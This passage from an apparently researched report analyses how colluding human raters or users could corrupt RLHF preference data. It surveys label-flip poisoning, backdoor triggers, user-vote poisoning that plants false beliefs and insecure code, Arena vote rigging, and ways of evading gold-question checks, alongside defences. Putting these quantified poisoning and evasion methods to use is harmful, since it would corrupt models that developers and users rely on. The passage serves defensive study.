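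All the shares so far have assumed that bad labels fall evenly across the data. Random assignment partly ensures this. Suppose a colluding group makes up 10% of a large pool, the platform randomly assigns three raters to each item, and the majority decides the label. The group then controls the result when at least two of the three raters belong to it, which happens on 3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 2.8% of items. With five raters per item, it would hold a majority on 0.9%.

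Colluders also do damage on panels where they lack a majority. With one colluder on a panel of three, the majority is wrong whenever either honest rater makes a mistake. If honest raters pick the better response 70% of the time, three of them reach the wrong majority on 21.6% of items. Replacing 10% of the pool with random clickers raises this to 24.2%, while replacing the same share with a group that always votes against the better response raises it to 30.9%.

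The position is far worse if raters can choose their items. Suppose that the group still does 10% of the work, that items have no fixed number of labels, and that honest raters spread themselves evenly. If the group puts all its work into 5% of the items, honest raters supply only 5% of their 90% there, or 4.5% of all labels. The group's local share, meaning the share of corrupted labels within that topic, is therefore

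0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

A response that 70% of honest raters prefer would win only 22% of these votes. A limit on labels per item wouldn't help by itself, because the targeted items would receive only 5% of all labels, and a group that does 10% of the labelling could supply every label on those items if it reached them first.

The group could also be much smaller. Under the same assumptions, 2% of the workforce is enough to reverse the result on this topic if p is 0.7, and 0.5% is enough if p is 0.55. In a workforce the size of HelpSteer3's, Mugo's 40 blocked accounts could reach a local share of 11%. Random assignment would prevent this if the platform drew from the whole workforce. But if only 200 people had qualified for the topic, the 40 accounts would be 20% of the pool even with random assignment.

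For training, the error rate on particular items matters more than the average across the dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that the expected loss on an item is an average of the loss against the true label and the loss against wrong ones, weighted by that item's error rate. Where the error rate is high, the wrong labels dominate, even if the rest of the data is clean. Pan and colleagues also used software to look for suspect labels in five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels. The flags are guesses, and even an exact error rate for a whole dataset wouldn't show whether the errors were concentrated on one topic.

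Correlation averaged over a whole dataset can be just as misleading. Suppose that assignment is random and that 10% of raters answer honestly except on a topic covering 5% of the items, where they always vote against the better response. The contamination fraction ε is then at most 0.5%. If p is 0.55 throughout and there is no other source of correlation, the better response gets 49.5% of the votes on that topic and loses. Yet the average correlation across all items is only about 0.0006, so by the formula for the effective number, 100 raters would still be equivalent to about 95 independent ones.

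## Experiments on random and chosen label flips

If this arithmetic carries over to real training, a model should tolerate many scattered errors but far fewer that push in the same direction. Researchers usually test this by flipping some of the labels in a finished preference dataset, training a model on the result and comparing it with a model trained on the original labels. In random flips, every label is equally likely to change, while in chosen flips the researchers change the labels that best serve some aim, as a steering group would try to do.

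### Random flips

In an early test, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets were "extremely noise invariant".

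That measure makes the damage look smaller than it is, because random guessing already gets half the comparisons right. A 7-billion-parameter reward model kept 78.9% of its original accuracy on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic about helpful and harmless answers. If a model scored 70% with the original labels, the same proportional drop would leave it at 55%, barely better than guessing. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 93.3% on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written judgments, so tolerance for flipped labels depends a good deal on the data.

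The reward models' confidence changed more than their accuracy did. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the better response wins moved towards 50%. This is to be expected, because random flips act like the separate reversers of the previous section. If they make up a share f of the labels, they change the observed rate from p to

q = f + (1 − 2f)p

With 30% of labels flipped, a response that 70% of raters prefer gets 58% of the labels, and its score advantage falls from 0.85 to 0.32. It still has the higher score, so accuracy, which only measures which score is higher, does not fall for this pair.

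*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a later experiment with more noise, in which reward models were trained with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones, then tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The score was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. It fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random. A random label is right about half the time, so 75% random labels are roughly equivalent to 37.5% flips.

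Measurements of the finished language model are less reassuring. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with some labels flipped. An AI judge then compared its answers with those of a model trained the same way on the original labels. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Some newer training methods avoided this decline.

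These results are compatible with the 2024 study because the two measure different things. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly even when its weaker scores give the language model less guidance. DPO trains the language model directly on the noisy labels, so its guidance comes straight from them.

### Chosen flips

The first experiments on chosen labels had different aims. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RankPoison, a method that makes a model write longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by length. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model give harmful answers. More recently, in *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and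 Kim (2026) flipped labels according to response length so that the data favoured shorter responses.

| Study | Model and dataset | Corrupted share | Outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 5% of labels | Longer answers than the clean model on 73.1% of prompts | 57.1% with 5% random flips among suitable labels |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XL reward model, HH-RLHF | Added pairs equal to 4.6% of the data | Wanted response beats the original favourite 87.8% of the time | 22.2% with clean data |
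| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XL reward model, Stanford Human Preferences | Added pairs equal to 1% of the data | 89.8% on the same measure | 64.7% with clean data |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, prompts and labels | Llama 2 7B, harmlessness part of HH-RLHF | 0.5% of examples | Harmfulness rating of 3.42 out of 5 | 2.26 with 0.5% chosen at random |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, labels only | Mistral 7B, same data | 25% of labels | About the same harm as 50% random flips | The 50% random flips |
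| Cho and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | 10% of labels | 51.7% accuracy | 62.3% with 10% random flips, 63.3% with none |

Cho and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they trained the same model with equal shares of random and length-based flips. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one percentage point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by 11.6 points. That left the model close to guessing and below the 57.0% it reached with 40% random flips. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the share of length-based flips rises (it was 54.3% at both 20% and 30%), so the exact figures deserve some caution. But length-based flips lowered accuracy by at least four points more than random flips at every rate tested.

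Honest raters who all favoured short answers could do similar damage through correlated errors. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where they knew the true preferences. When they tied the flips to one irrelevant feature, DPO learned a direction of preference about 54% further from the truth than with random flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also made the chance of a flip depend on the item, and DPO was one of the two methods whose results fell fastest.

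RankPoison lengthened a language model's answers while changing the reward model only slightly. With the original labels, the reward model scored the longer response higher 41.5% of the time. RankPoison raised this to 50.2%, which removed a mild preference for shorter responses without creating one for longer responses. The language model's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (36%), compared with 74 tokens under the random control. That control flipped only labels whose reversal would favour the longer response, so the gap between RankPoison and fully random flips would probably have been wider.

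The chosen flips were also harder to notice. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. The share of prompts to which the language model gave harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the random control. A developer who tested only for safety would therefore have worried more about the random flips, although the chosen flips did more to change the model as Wang, Wu and colleagues intended.

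The attack in *Best-of-Venom* would also be missed by standard tests. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons was 71.8% both before and after the attack. In most of the experiments, a single round of further training against the corrupted reward model doubled how often the language model produced the kind of answer the attacker wanted. But Baumgärtner and colleagues wrote new responses and added them to the dataset, and some of this text also went into the language model's initial fine-tuning. A rater who can only choose between two existing responses has much less power. The control was a clean dataset, so the experiment can't show how much worse chosen additions are than random ones.

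Pathmanathan and colleagues found that corrupting 0.5% of the data, about 212 of 42,537 examples, can be enough to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. To create one, they had to edit prompts as well as labels. At 0.1%, choosing which examples to corrupt worked no better, in any way that mattered, than picking them at random.

Attacks that changed only labels and aimed to produce harmful answers to ordinary prompts had to corrupt far more of the data. Flipping a deliberately chosen 25% of the labels did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random, which leaves no information about which response people prefer. However, a developer would have good reason to notice that a quarter of the labels had been flipped.

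They also chose the labels with the help of a model already trained on clean data, which raters wouldn't normally have. The labels that mattered most differed between models. Llama 2's barely overlapped with those of the other two models tested, and Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of the top 0.5%, so a group that planned its flips using a different model from the developer's would probably do less damage.

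*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a malicious annotator who can change only the label "arguably the most realistic scenario". That makes RankPoison, the length experiment and the 25% result more relevant to colluding raters than the better-known 0.5% result. The 5% and 25% results probably differ largely because the honest labels contain different amounts of evidence against each attack's aim. Safety labels contain little information about length, so a few flips can change the model's preference for long answers. An attack meant to make a model generally harmful has to outweigh honest labels throughout a harmlessness dataset.

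### One user's votes

Ordinary users have less control over the data than any of these researchers, but they can choose what to ask. In *LLM Hypnosis*, listed for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can write prompts and vote on the replies but can't write or edit them. They simulated this user's votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback from UltraFeedback, and trained Zephyr-7B on the result, mainly using KTO, a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses.

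In one experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples promoted belief in an invented animal called a "wag". Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the kind of prompt the user wrote. For comparison, placing the false answers directly in the training data raised the figure to 97%. The model's score on a short general knowledge test hardly changed.

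With the same number of malicious examples, false financial news rose from 34% to 80.7% of multiple-choice answers. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that the ordinary feedback couldn't cancel the malicious votes because most of it concerned other behaviour. In this report's terms, the contamination fraction was about 1%, but the local share was probably close to 100%.

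The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious examples in a dataset of 5,000, the model didn't repeat the false claims about invented animals or financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it did so in 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 malicious examples, the model used the insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended coding answers, perhaps because it could already produce the pattern and training only had to make it more frequent.

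DPO also gave weaker results than KTO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The 11% is far below the 51–65% that Hillel and colleagues got with KTO, although they call the two methods' results comparable. It is safer to conclude that both methods were vulnerable, but to very different degrees.

The number of colluders needed depends less on the size of the dataset than on the vote limit per account, the behaviour they want from the model and how much honest feedback exists on the same topic. One colluder may be enough if the platform accepts 100 or 200 votes from the same person on a topic that nobody else rates. With a limit of ten votes per account, the same campaign would need 10 to 20 accounts. On these figures, an attempt to make the model describe an invented animal unprompted would need at least 500 accounts and would still usually fail.

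Two hundred ratings isn't much work for paid raters either. The median participant in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* labelled 67 comparisons, so three such people would supply about 200. But unlike the user in *LLM Hypnosis*, who supplies the topic, paid raters often have to judge the prompts a platform gives them, so three people would rarely see the topic they wanted to influence.

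This remains a simulation on open models. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems, which may discard suspicious votes before training.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Two studies from 2025 used records of past votes to simulate vote rigging on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena. The site hides the models' names until visitors vote, but both studies assumed that an attacker could usually tell which models wrote the answers.

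*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many votes an attacker would need to move a highly ranked model if they voted only when that model appeared. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth would take 322 votes, or 0.7% of the votes it already had, and raising it to first would take 3,127. Moving a Gemini model from second to first would take 696. The differences partly reflect how close the models' scores were.

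The attacker would have to submit many more prompts than the votes they want to cast, because the chosen model rarely appears. Casting the 322 votes would take about 18,000 prompts. One person sending a prompt every minute for eight hours a day would need more than five weeks. The 3,127 votes would take 206,000 prompts. Using many accounts would get around a limit per account, but it wouldn't reduce the total number of prompts.

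In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that hundreds of rigged votes could raise a model's rank, whereas the earlier approach could need more than 10,000 interactions to gain one place. They used votes on every pair of models, because a Bradley–Terry ranking fits all the scores together and a vote between two models can therefore change the position of a third. Their tests started from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. In one demonstration they raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one.

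Arena already had countermeasures including bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and detection of malicious users. Its developers worked with the first study's researchers and were adding CAPTCHA tests and logins. The researchers estimate, from a cost model rather than a live attack, that these measures make rigging substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues tried several defences in their simulation and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. They accept that a daily limit per internet address could stop a campaign that needs 10,000 votes. The limit would be less effective against a campaign that needs a few hundred, especially if the attacker had many addresses.

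When the first study appeared in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to rig its rankings. The vote counts also don't apply to reward models, because a leaderboard gives each AI model a single score, while a reward model has to learn which features people like from the text of the responses. A few hundred votes could move a close ranking without affecting what a reward model learns.

### From edited datasets to groups of raters

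None of these experiments used a group of human raters. Most edited a finished dataset, so they measure what coordinated labels could do once they were in the training data. They don't test how a group would recruit members, be assigned the right items and pass the platform's checks. All the experiments trained fairly small open models, which may respond differently from the much larger models that leading developers use.

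*LLM Hypnosis* comes closest to simulating an account, but it has only one malicious user and no account history for a platform to examine. The Arena studies simulate votes without dividing them among a realistic population of voters. The simulation in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* includes separate colluding workers, but it studies how to combine their labels and doesn't train a language model on them. A more realistic test would give each simulated rater an account, a work history and a limited choice of items, and then train a model on the labels that passed the platform's checks.

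Some of what is missing can be estimated. If a group does a share g of the labelling and flips a share h of its own labels, the contamination fraction is

ε = g × h

Reaching RankPoison's 5% of flipped labels would require a group that did 10% of the work to flip half its labels. A group that did 25% of the work would have to flip one in five, and if every rater took part, each would have to flip one in twenty. A small group's behavior would therefore look very suspicious, while a large group could be less conspicuous but would be harder to recruit. A quarter of the raters would be ten people on a team of 40, like InstructGPT's, and 1,600 in a workforce of 6,400, like HelpSteer3's.

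Random assignment further weakens the group. Wang, Wu and colleagues could pick the 5% of labels that were most useful to flip from the whole dataset. Raters who received a random tenth of the items would see only about a tenth of those labels, and would have to make up the rest of the 5% with less useful ones. Majority votes on each item would also cancel many of the group's flips. A real group that flipped 5% of the labels would therefore probably have less effect than the flips in the experiment.

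These obstacles mostly disappear when users vote on answers to their own prompts, because the company doesn't assign their questions and can't mix in test questions.

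## Checking raters against known answers

In practice, a rater's labels must pass the platform's checks before anyone trains on them. A common check is to mix known-answer questions, or gold questions, into the ordinary work. These are items for which the platform already has the correct answer.

### How the test works

According to *Quality Management*, by the data-labelling company Appen, the owner of a job writes the test questions and their answers. Workers whose accuracy on these questions falls below a set minimum lose access to the job, and Appen replaces their judgments with those of someone who has stayed above it. Workers get these questions in an entry quiz and throughout the job, according to Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*, so they have to keep trying after they pass the quiz.

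Suppose a platform gives each rater 20 two-way questions and requires 16 right answers. Someone who clicks at random has an even chance on each, so the probability of passing is

P(at least 16 of 20) = (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.6%

The five numbers in brackets count the ways of getting exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. About six in a thousand random clickers would pass. The test doesn't compare raters with each other, so unlike a majority vote it works even if most of the workforce is clicking at random. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, so a rater who supplies 400 labels would get 20 questions.

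The test is fair to honest raters only if the answers are clear. If the platform used ordinary comparisons on which 70% of honest raters agree, an honest rater would pass only 24% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, therefore recommend questions that have near-certain answers but look like the rest of the work. To find these questions, they use a reward model to estimate how likely people are to prefer the first response in each comparison, and the platform keeps the comparisons where this estimate is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model predicted the human label correctly more than 90% of the time for the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about. Human experts can then remove any doubtful questions.

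Liu, Cai and colleagues tested 90 annotators from Prolific with hidden questions that had known answers, and with obvious attention checks such as an instruction to select the first option. People who got every hidden question right were more accurate on the remaining items than people who missed one. The attention checks were worse at separating careful annotators from careless ones.

Some platforms use harder questions. According to Scale AI's documentation, scores in most healthy projects cluster around 70–80%, a sign that the questions cover the full range of difficulty in the work. But a worker who is right 75% of the time would fail the 16-of-20 test 59% of the time, so these platforms need a lower pass mark or many more questions.

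Raters who know the pass mark may also reduce their effort until they are only just above it, so more of the results depend on luck. In a model that allows for this, Liu, Cai and colleagues find that the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. At that rate, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4. If raters' effort didn't respond to the test, the variance would shrink exponentially. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

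### When raters share the questions

These calculations assume that raters do not know the questions in advance. But suppose the platform draws 20 questions for each account from a fixed pool of 500, and one group runs 40 accounts, the number Mugo said Outlier had blocked. Each question has a 96% chance of not reaching a particular account, so it has a 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%, chance of reaching none of them. Together, the 40 accounts would therefore see about 80% of the pool.

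If the group knows the answers to those questions, its next account can click at random on everything else and still get about 90% of the test right. It would pass 96% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an account that clicks at random on every question. Researchers have shown that cooperating workers can recognise known-answer questions, especially when a platform reuses a small pool. With a pool of 5,000 questions, the group would have seen only 15% of them, and its next account would pass about 3% of the time. But a group with 400 accounts would have seen 80% of them.

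Feedback on test questions makes it easier for workers to share the answers. Appen also uses test questions for training and advises job owners to explain each answer clearly, which helps both honest workers and anyone keeping a list of the answers. To avoid this, Appen offers "secret" test questions that don't affect a worker's score or trigger a rejection. The job owner has to review the results by hand.

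The obvious remedy is to retire questions before they spread. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes that new questions are difficult and costly to make, and describes "programmatic gold", which software generates from data already known to be correct. A large workforce would still need a great many questions. HelpSteer3's annotators supplied roughly 25 labels each, so the square-root rule suggests giving each of them five questions. Giving 6,400 people five questions that nobody else sees would take 32,000 questions, nearly as many as the 40,000 comparisons in the dataset.

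Alternatively, trusted staff can re-rate a random sample of finished work without telling raters which items they will check. The sample consists of ordinary items, so there is no set of test items to leak. However, the checking takes staff time. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes reducing that time by arranging workers in layers, with a supervisor checking the top layer and each layer checking the one below. The method is meant for tasks with objective answers, and it relies on workers wanting to be paid. A group trying to steer the results could still approve its own members' work in the layer below if it were willing to lose some pay.

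Occasional checks by trusted people can be more useful than comparisons among raters. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied a simple rule that pays raters for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on randomly chosen items and pays a flat rate for the rest. They proved that this rule gives a stronger guarantee of honesty, and needs fewer trusted checks, than rules that also reward agreement between raters. Raters can agree with each other by all basing their answers on something easy to see, such as an essay's length, but this doesn't help them agree with someone who has read the essay. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) argues that the theorem's assumptions partly build in its conclusion, but accepts that such easy signals are common enough to make the criticism of rewarding agreement between raters serious.

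Known-answer questions are also poor at catching raters who ask a chatbot. The platform picks questions with clear answers, and if a reward model helps choose them, they are questions that an AI model is already confident about. A chatbot will probably get them right, so raters who use the same chatbot could all pass even though they make correlated errors on harder comparisons.

### Honest on every topic but one

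A steering group can pass the test without seeing any questions in advance. Suppose its members get 95% of questions right, as other careful raters do, except on one topic, where they always give the wrong answer. If that topic makes up 5% of the work and the platform draws its test questions at random from the work, a set of 20 contains one question on the topic on average, and 36% of sets contain none. A member passes the 16-of-20 test 96% of the time, while an honest rater passes 99.7% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 19 would exclude 59% of the group, but also 26% of the honest raters.

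Twenty questions on the right topic would expose the whole group, but the platform has to know which topic to test. It could list subjects that someone might want to influence, such as elections, medicines or well-known companies, and reserve some checks for each. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) spreads its checks across categories like this. Native speakers judged whether the values in texts were inappropriate. Each combination of language and category had 50 texts, including 10 that were almost certainly inappropriate. Annotators had to flag more than 95% of these almost certainly inappropriate texts in their language.

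That design would catch someone who ignored a whole category, unless there were very many categories. But every check has the same expected answer, so an annotator who flagged everything would get a perfect score. The pass mark also covers all the categories in a language together, so if there were ten categories, an annotator could miss four of the ten checks in one category and still pass.

A group of raters could also behave well until the platform trusts it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for raters whose labels drift over time. These checks could also catch raters who deliberately change how they label, if the checks cover their topic.

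Choosing test questions by how certain a reward model is of their answers makes the problem worse. Topics that divide people contain few comparisons with near-certain answers, so they would supply few test questions. And if a steering group has already influenced the reward model on its topic, the "known" answers on that topic may be the ones the group promoted.

### What a small trusted sample can do

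The methods so far use trusted answers to test raters one at a time. In theory, combining those answers with the patterns in everyone's ratings can achieve more, even if most raters are colluding.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers n workers who rate n items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the workers is reliable. The others can coordinate freely and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave. A manager rates a few items personally and wants to identify the best items in the set.

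The platform first assigns each worker a random selection of items. Two workers rarely rate the same ones, so the algorithm can't simply compare workers in pairs. It builds a table with a row for each worker and estimates which items would be that worker's favourites if they had rated everything. While doing so, it limits how many different patterns the table can contain by capping the sum of the table's singular values, which stands in for its rank. This removes most of the random noise, which doesn't follow a simple pattern.

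Reliable workers broadly agree about which items are best, so their rows look alike and form a cluster with a share α of the workforce. Colluders can form clusters too, but there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or at most two if α is 0.4. The manager's ratings then show which cluster to trust. The full algorithm keeps the αn rows that best match the manager's ratings and averages them to choose the items.

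The manager's ratings are essential when α is below one half, because colluders could then copy the reliable workers' whole pattern of ratings with the items shuffled. No one could tell from the workers' data which pattern was genuine.

The method needs this many ratings:

- from each worker: Õ(1/(βα³ε⁴))
- from the manager: Õ(1/(βε²))

β is the fraction of items the manager wants to keep, so β = 0.5 means the better half. The tolerance ε is how far the average quality of the chosen items may fall below that of the truly best ones. Elsewhere in this report, ε is the contamination fraction. Õ means the formula omits constant and logarithmic factors. The manager's workload depends on α only through one of those logarithms.

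Neither formula contains n. The manager only has to choose among a few large clusters, and the maximum number of clusters depends on α, not on the number of workers. Each additional worker adds a row to estimate but also brings new ratings. Because all the reliable rows follow roughly the same pattern, the evidence about that pattern grows with the workforce. The total number of ratings needed still grows, and if there are more items than workers, each worker has to rate proportionally more.

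With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 312,500 ratings per worker and 200 for the manager. These aren't forecasts, because the formulas omit some factors, but 312,500 is far more ratings than a paid rater could do. Steinhardt and colleagues say their bound for workers is probably not the best possible. The formula they hope for would give about 230 ratings per worker.

A bound on average loss also allows a group of raters to steer the labels on one topic. If a topic supplies 5% of the chosen items, all of them could be worthless and the average loss would still be within ε = 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't limit the share of corrupted labels within such a topic. It also requires the reliable workers to make independent errors, but honest raters who all like long answers would make correlated ones.

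*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended the idea beyond ratings to semi-verified learning, in which a small set of verified data accompanies a large untrusted one. An algorithm first produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is accurate, and then uses the verified data to pick out an accurate one. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified points proportional to about log m, so even a long list needs few checks.

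Later researchers applied this approach to training a classifier on a crowd's labels. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) showed that one expert answer can be enough if 40% of the labellers are perfect and the rest behave arbitrarily. In general, the method needs at most 2/α expert answers, where α is the share of perfect labellers. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) allows the good labellers to make some mistakes and also covers pairwise comparisons.

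Zeng and Shen's method asks many workers about each item. Suppose 40% of them are good and err 2% of the time. Even if all the others collude, only about 61% of workers can be wrong on the same item, so a larger majority must be right. To be safe, the method accepts the majority's answer only if about 90% agree. Otherwise it asks the trusted expert and removes everyone who gave the wrong answer. Colluders therefore risk removal when they answer wrongly. This would work well against a group that lies on one topic, because its lies would cause the disagreements that trigger a check.

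### When there is no agreed answer

On preference data, however, honest raters would cause those disagreements too. Zeng and Shen require good workers to err less than α/16 of the time, which is 2.5% if α is 0.4. If 70% of honest raters prefer one response and the expert agrees with them, the other 30% would be counted as wrong and removed. After three such checks, about two-thirds of the honest raters would be gone.

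A developer can drop the comparisons that people disagree about. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes doing this for a reward model benchmark. A small group of PhD students judged responses against written criteria, and the researchers removed the 15% of samples on which the students still failed to reach a consensus. Dropping disputed comparisons makes checking easier, but it can also remove the topics on which a developer most needs to know what people prefer.

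Whoever supplies the trusted answers also decides whose preferences count. For example, the method in *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) can recover the opinions of full-time students from a large survey that doesn't record who is a student, if a few known students rate some of the items. The mathematics is the same whether the other respondents are colluders or people who aren't students. In the paper's model, each person rates r items and members of the group of interest err with probability p. Recovery is possible if the group's share of respondents exceeds 1/(2 − 2p)^r. If each person rates ten items, this threshold is about 0.1% with no errors and 3.5% if p is 0.3. But the method needs more than a million people for 1,000 items, even if each person rates only two.

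If a developer's own staff supply the trusted answers, a check measures agreement with the staff. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a formula for how often a rater and an expert will agree on a comparison:

P(agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

Here η is the rater's attentiveness, as in Cai and Li's model, and p and p_e are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert prefer the first response. If both probabilities are 0.7, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take roughly 420 checked items. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, even under optimistic assumptions, three real datasets require 100 to 500 checks per rater. They argue that a company able to pay for so much expert time could have the experts do the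 labelling.

One proposed check is to show raters some comparisons twice and measure how often they give the same answer. This doesn't require comparisons with an agreed answer, and it should catch random clickers with fewer checks than known-answer questions would. But it would miss a group of raters colluding to steer results on a topic, because they would vote the same way each time.

An expert audit aimed at the right topic is more promising. If a group always votes against the response that 70% of honest raters prefer, its members will agree with the expert only 30% of the time, and about 31 checks on that topic could distinguish one of them from a careful rater. But a rater who supplies 400 labels will have only about 20 on a topic that makes up 5% of the work. The developer would have to work out which accounts belong together and combine their records, and even then the accounts could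 belong to an honest minority.

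## Estimating each rater's reliability from agreement

A developer who can't afford enough trusted answers can compare the raters with one another. Raters who usually agree with the others are probably careful, so their labels can count for more in training. This needs no experts and works well against careless raters whose errors are independent. It can fail badly against raters who share answers, because they always agree with each other.

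### Guessing the answers and scoring the raters

The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. If we knew the right answers, we could easily score the raters, and if we knew how good the raters were, we could make a good guess at the answers. Dawid and Skene's method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote on each item, and then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

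1. Use the current estimates of the raters' accuracy to work out how probable each answer is for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's accuracy.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM. Suppose that one rater has an estimated accuracy of 90% and two others have 60%. The first picks response A and the other two pick B. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

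(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being better, even though it lost the vote. In the second step, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a right answer on this item, and the others get 0.2 each.

Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the raters err independently given the true answer. If one person gives the same answer from three accounts and is right 70% of the time, the odds that the answer is correct should be 7 to 3. The formula cubes these odds to about 12.7 to 1, or a 93% chance of being right. The second step then raises the accounts' accuracy scores, because their answers now appear to be nearly always right.

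### From right answers to preferences

Dawid and Skene's method needs several raters on each item, but most preference datasets have only one. In 2013, Chen, Bennett and colleagues proposed a model called Crowd-BT, which adds rater reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. For a winning response w and a losing response l, the probability that a rater prefers w is

P = c σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − c) σ(r_l − r_w)

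A rater with c = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with c = ½ picks at random, and one with c = 0 always reverses the choice drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. This is Cai and Li's attentiveness model with η = 2c − 1, extended to negative values of η. All the raters share one set of scores, so the method can compare a rater with people who labelled different pairs.

More recent methods often put the reliability inside the logistic function:

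P = σ(β(r_w − r_l))

Here β is positive for a good rater, zero for a random one and negative for one who tends to pick the worse response. Crowd-BT better describes someone who sometimes clicks without reading, while the signed form better describes someone who reads everything but struggles when the responses are close in quality. If the score gap is 1, a rater with c = 0.75 and a rater with β = 0.5 both pick the better response about 62% of the time. If the gap is 4, the first rater picks it only 74% of the time and the second 88%.

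### Four recent methods

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the signed formula with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. It alternates between estimating the items' scores and estimating each rater's β. For the second task it uses the formula

β = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²)

where d_i is the score of the item the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The κ_i are positive numbers that come from a mathematical trick for replacing the logistic function with a simpler quadratic one. If a rater mostly chooses higher-scoring items, the top of the fraction is positive and so is β. If they mostly choose lower-scoring items, β is negative.

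On real data, BoRaEM improved little on the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces looked older. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for Bradley–Terry. Spammers had already been removed from that dataset using known-answer questions, which may have left little room for improvement. On 11,763 comparisons of how difficult passages were to read, BoRaEM ordered 69.6% of pairs correctly, Bradley–Terry 68.0% and Crowd-BT 70.0%.

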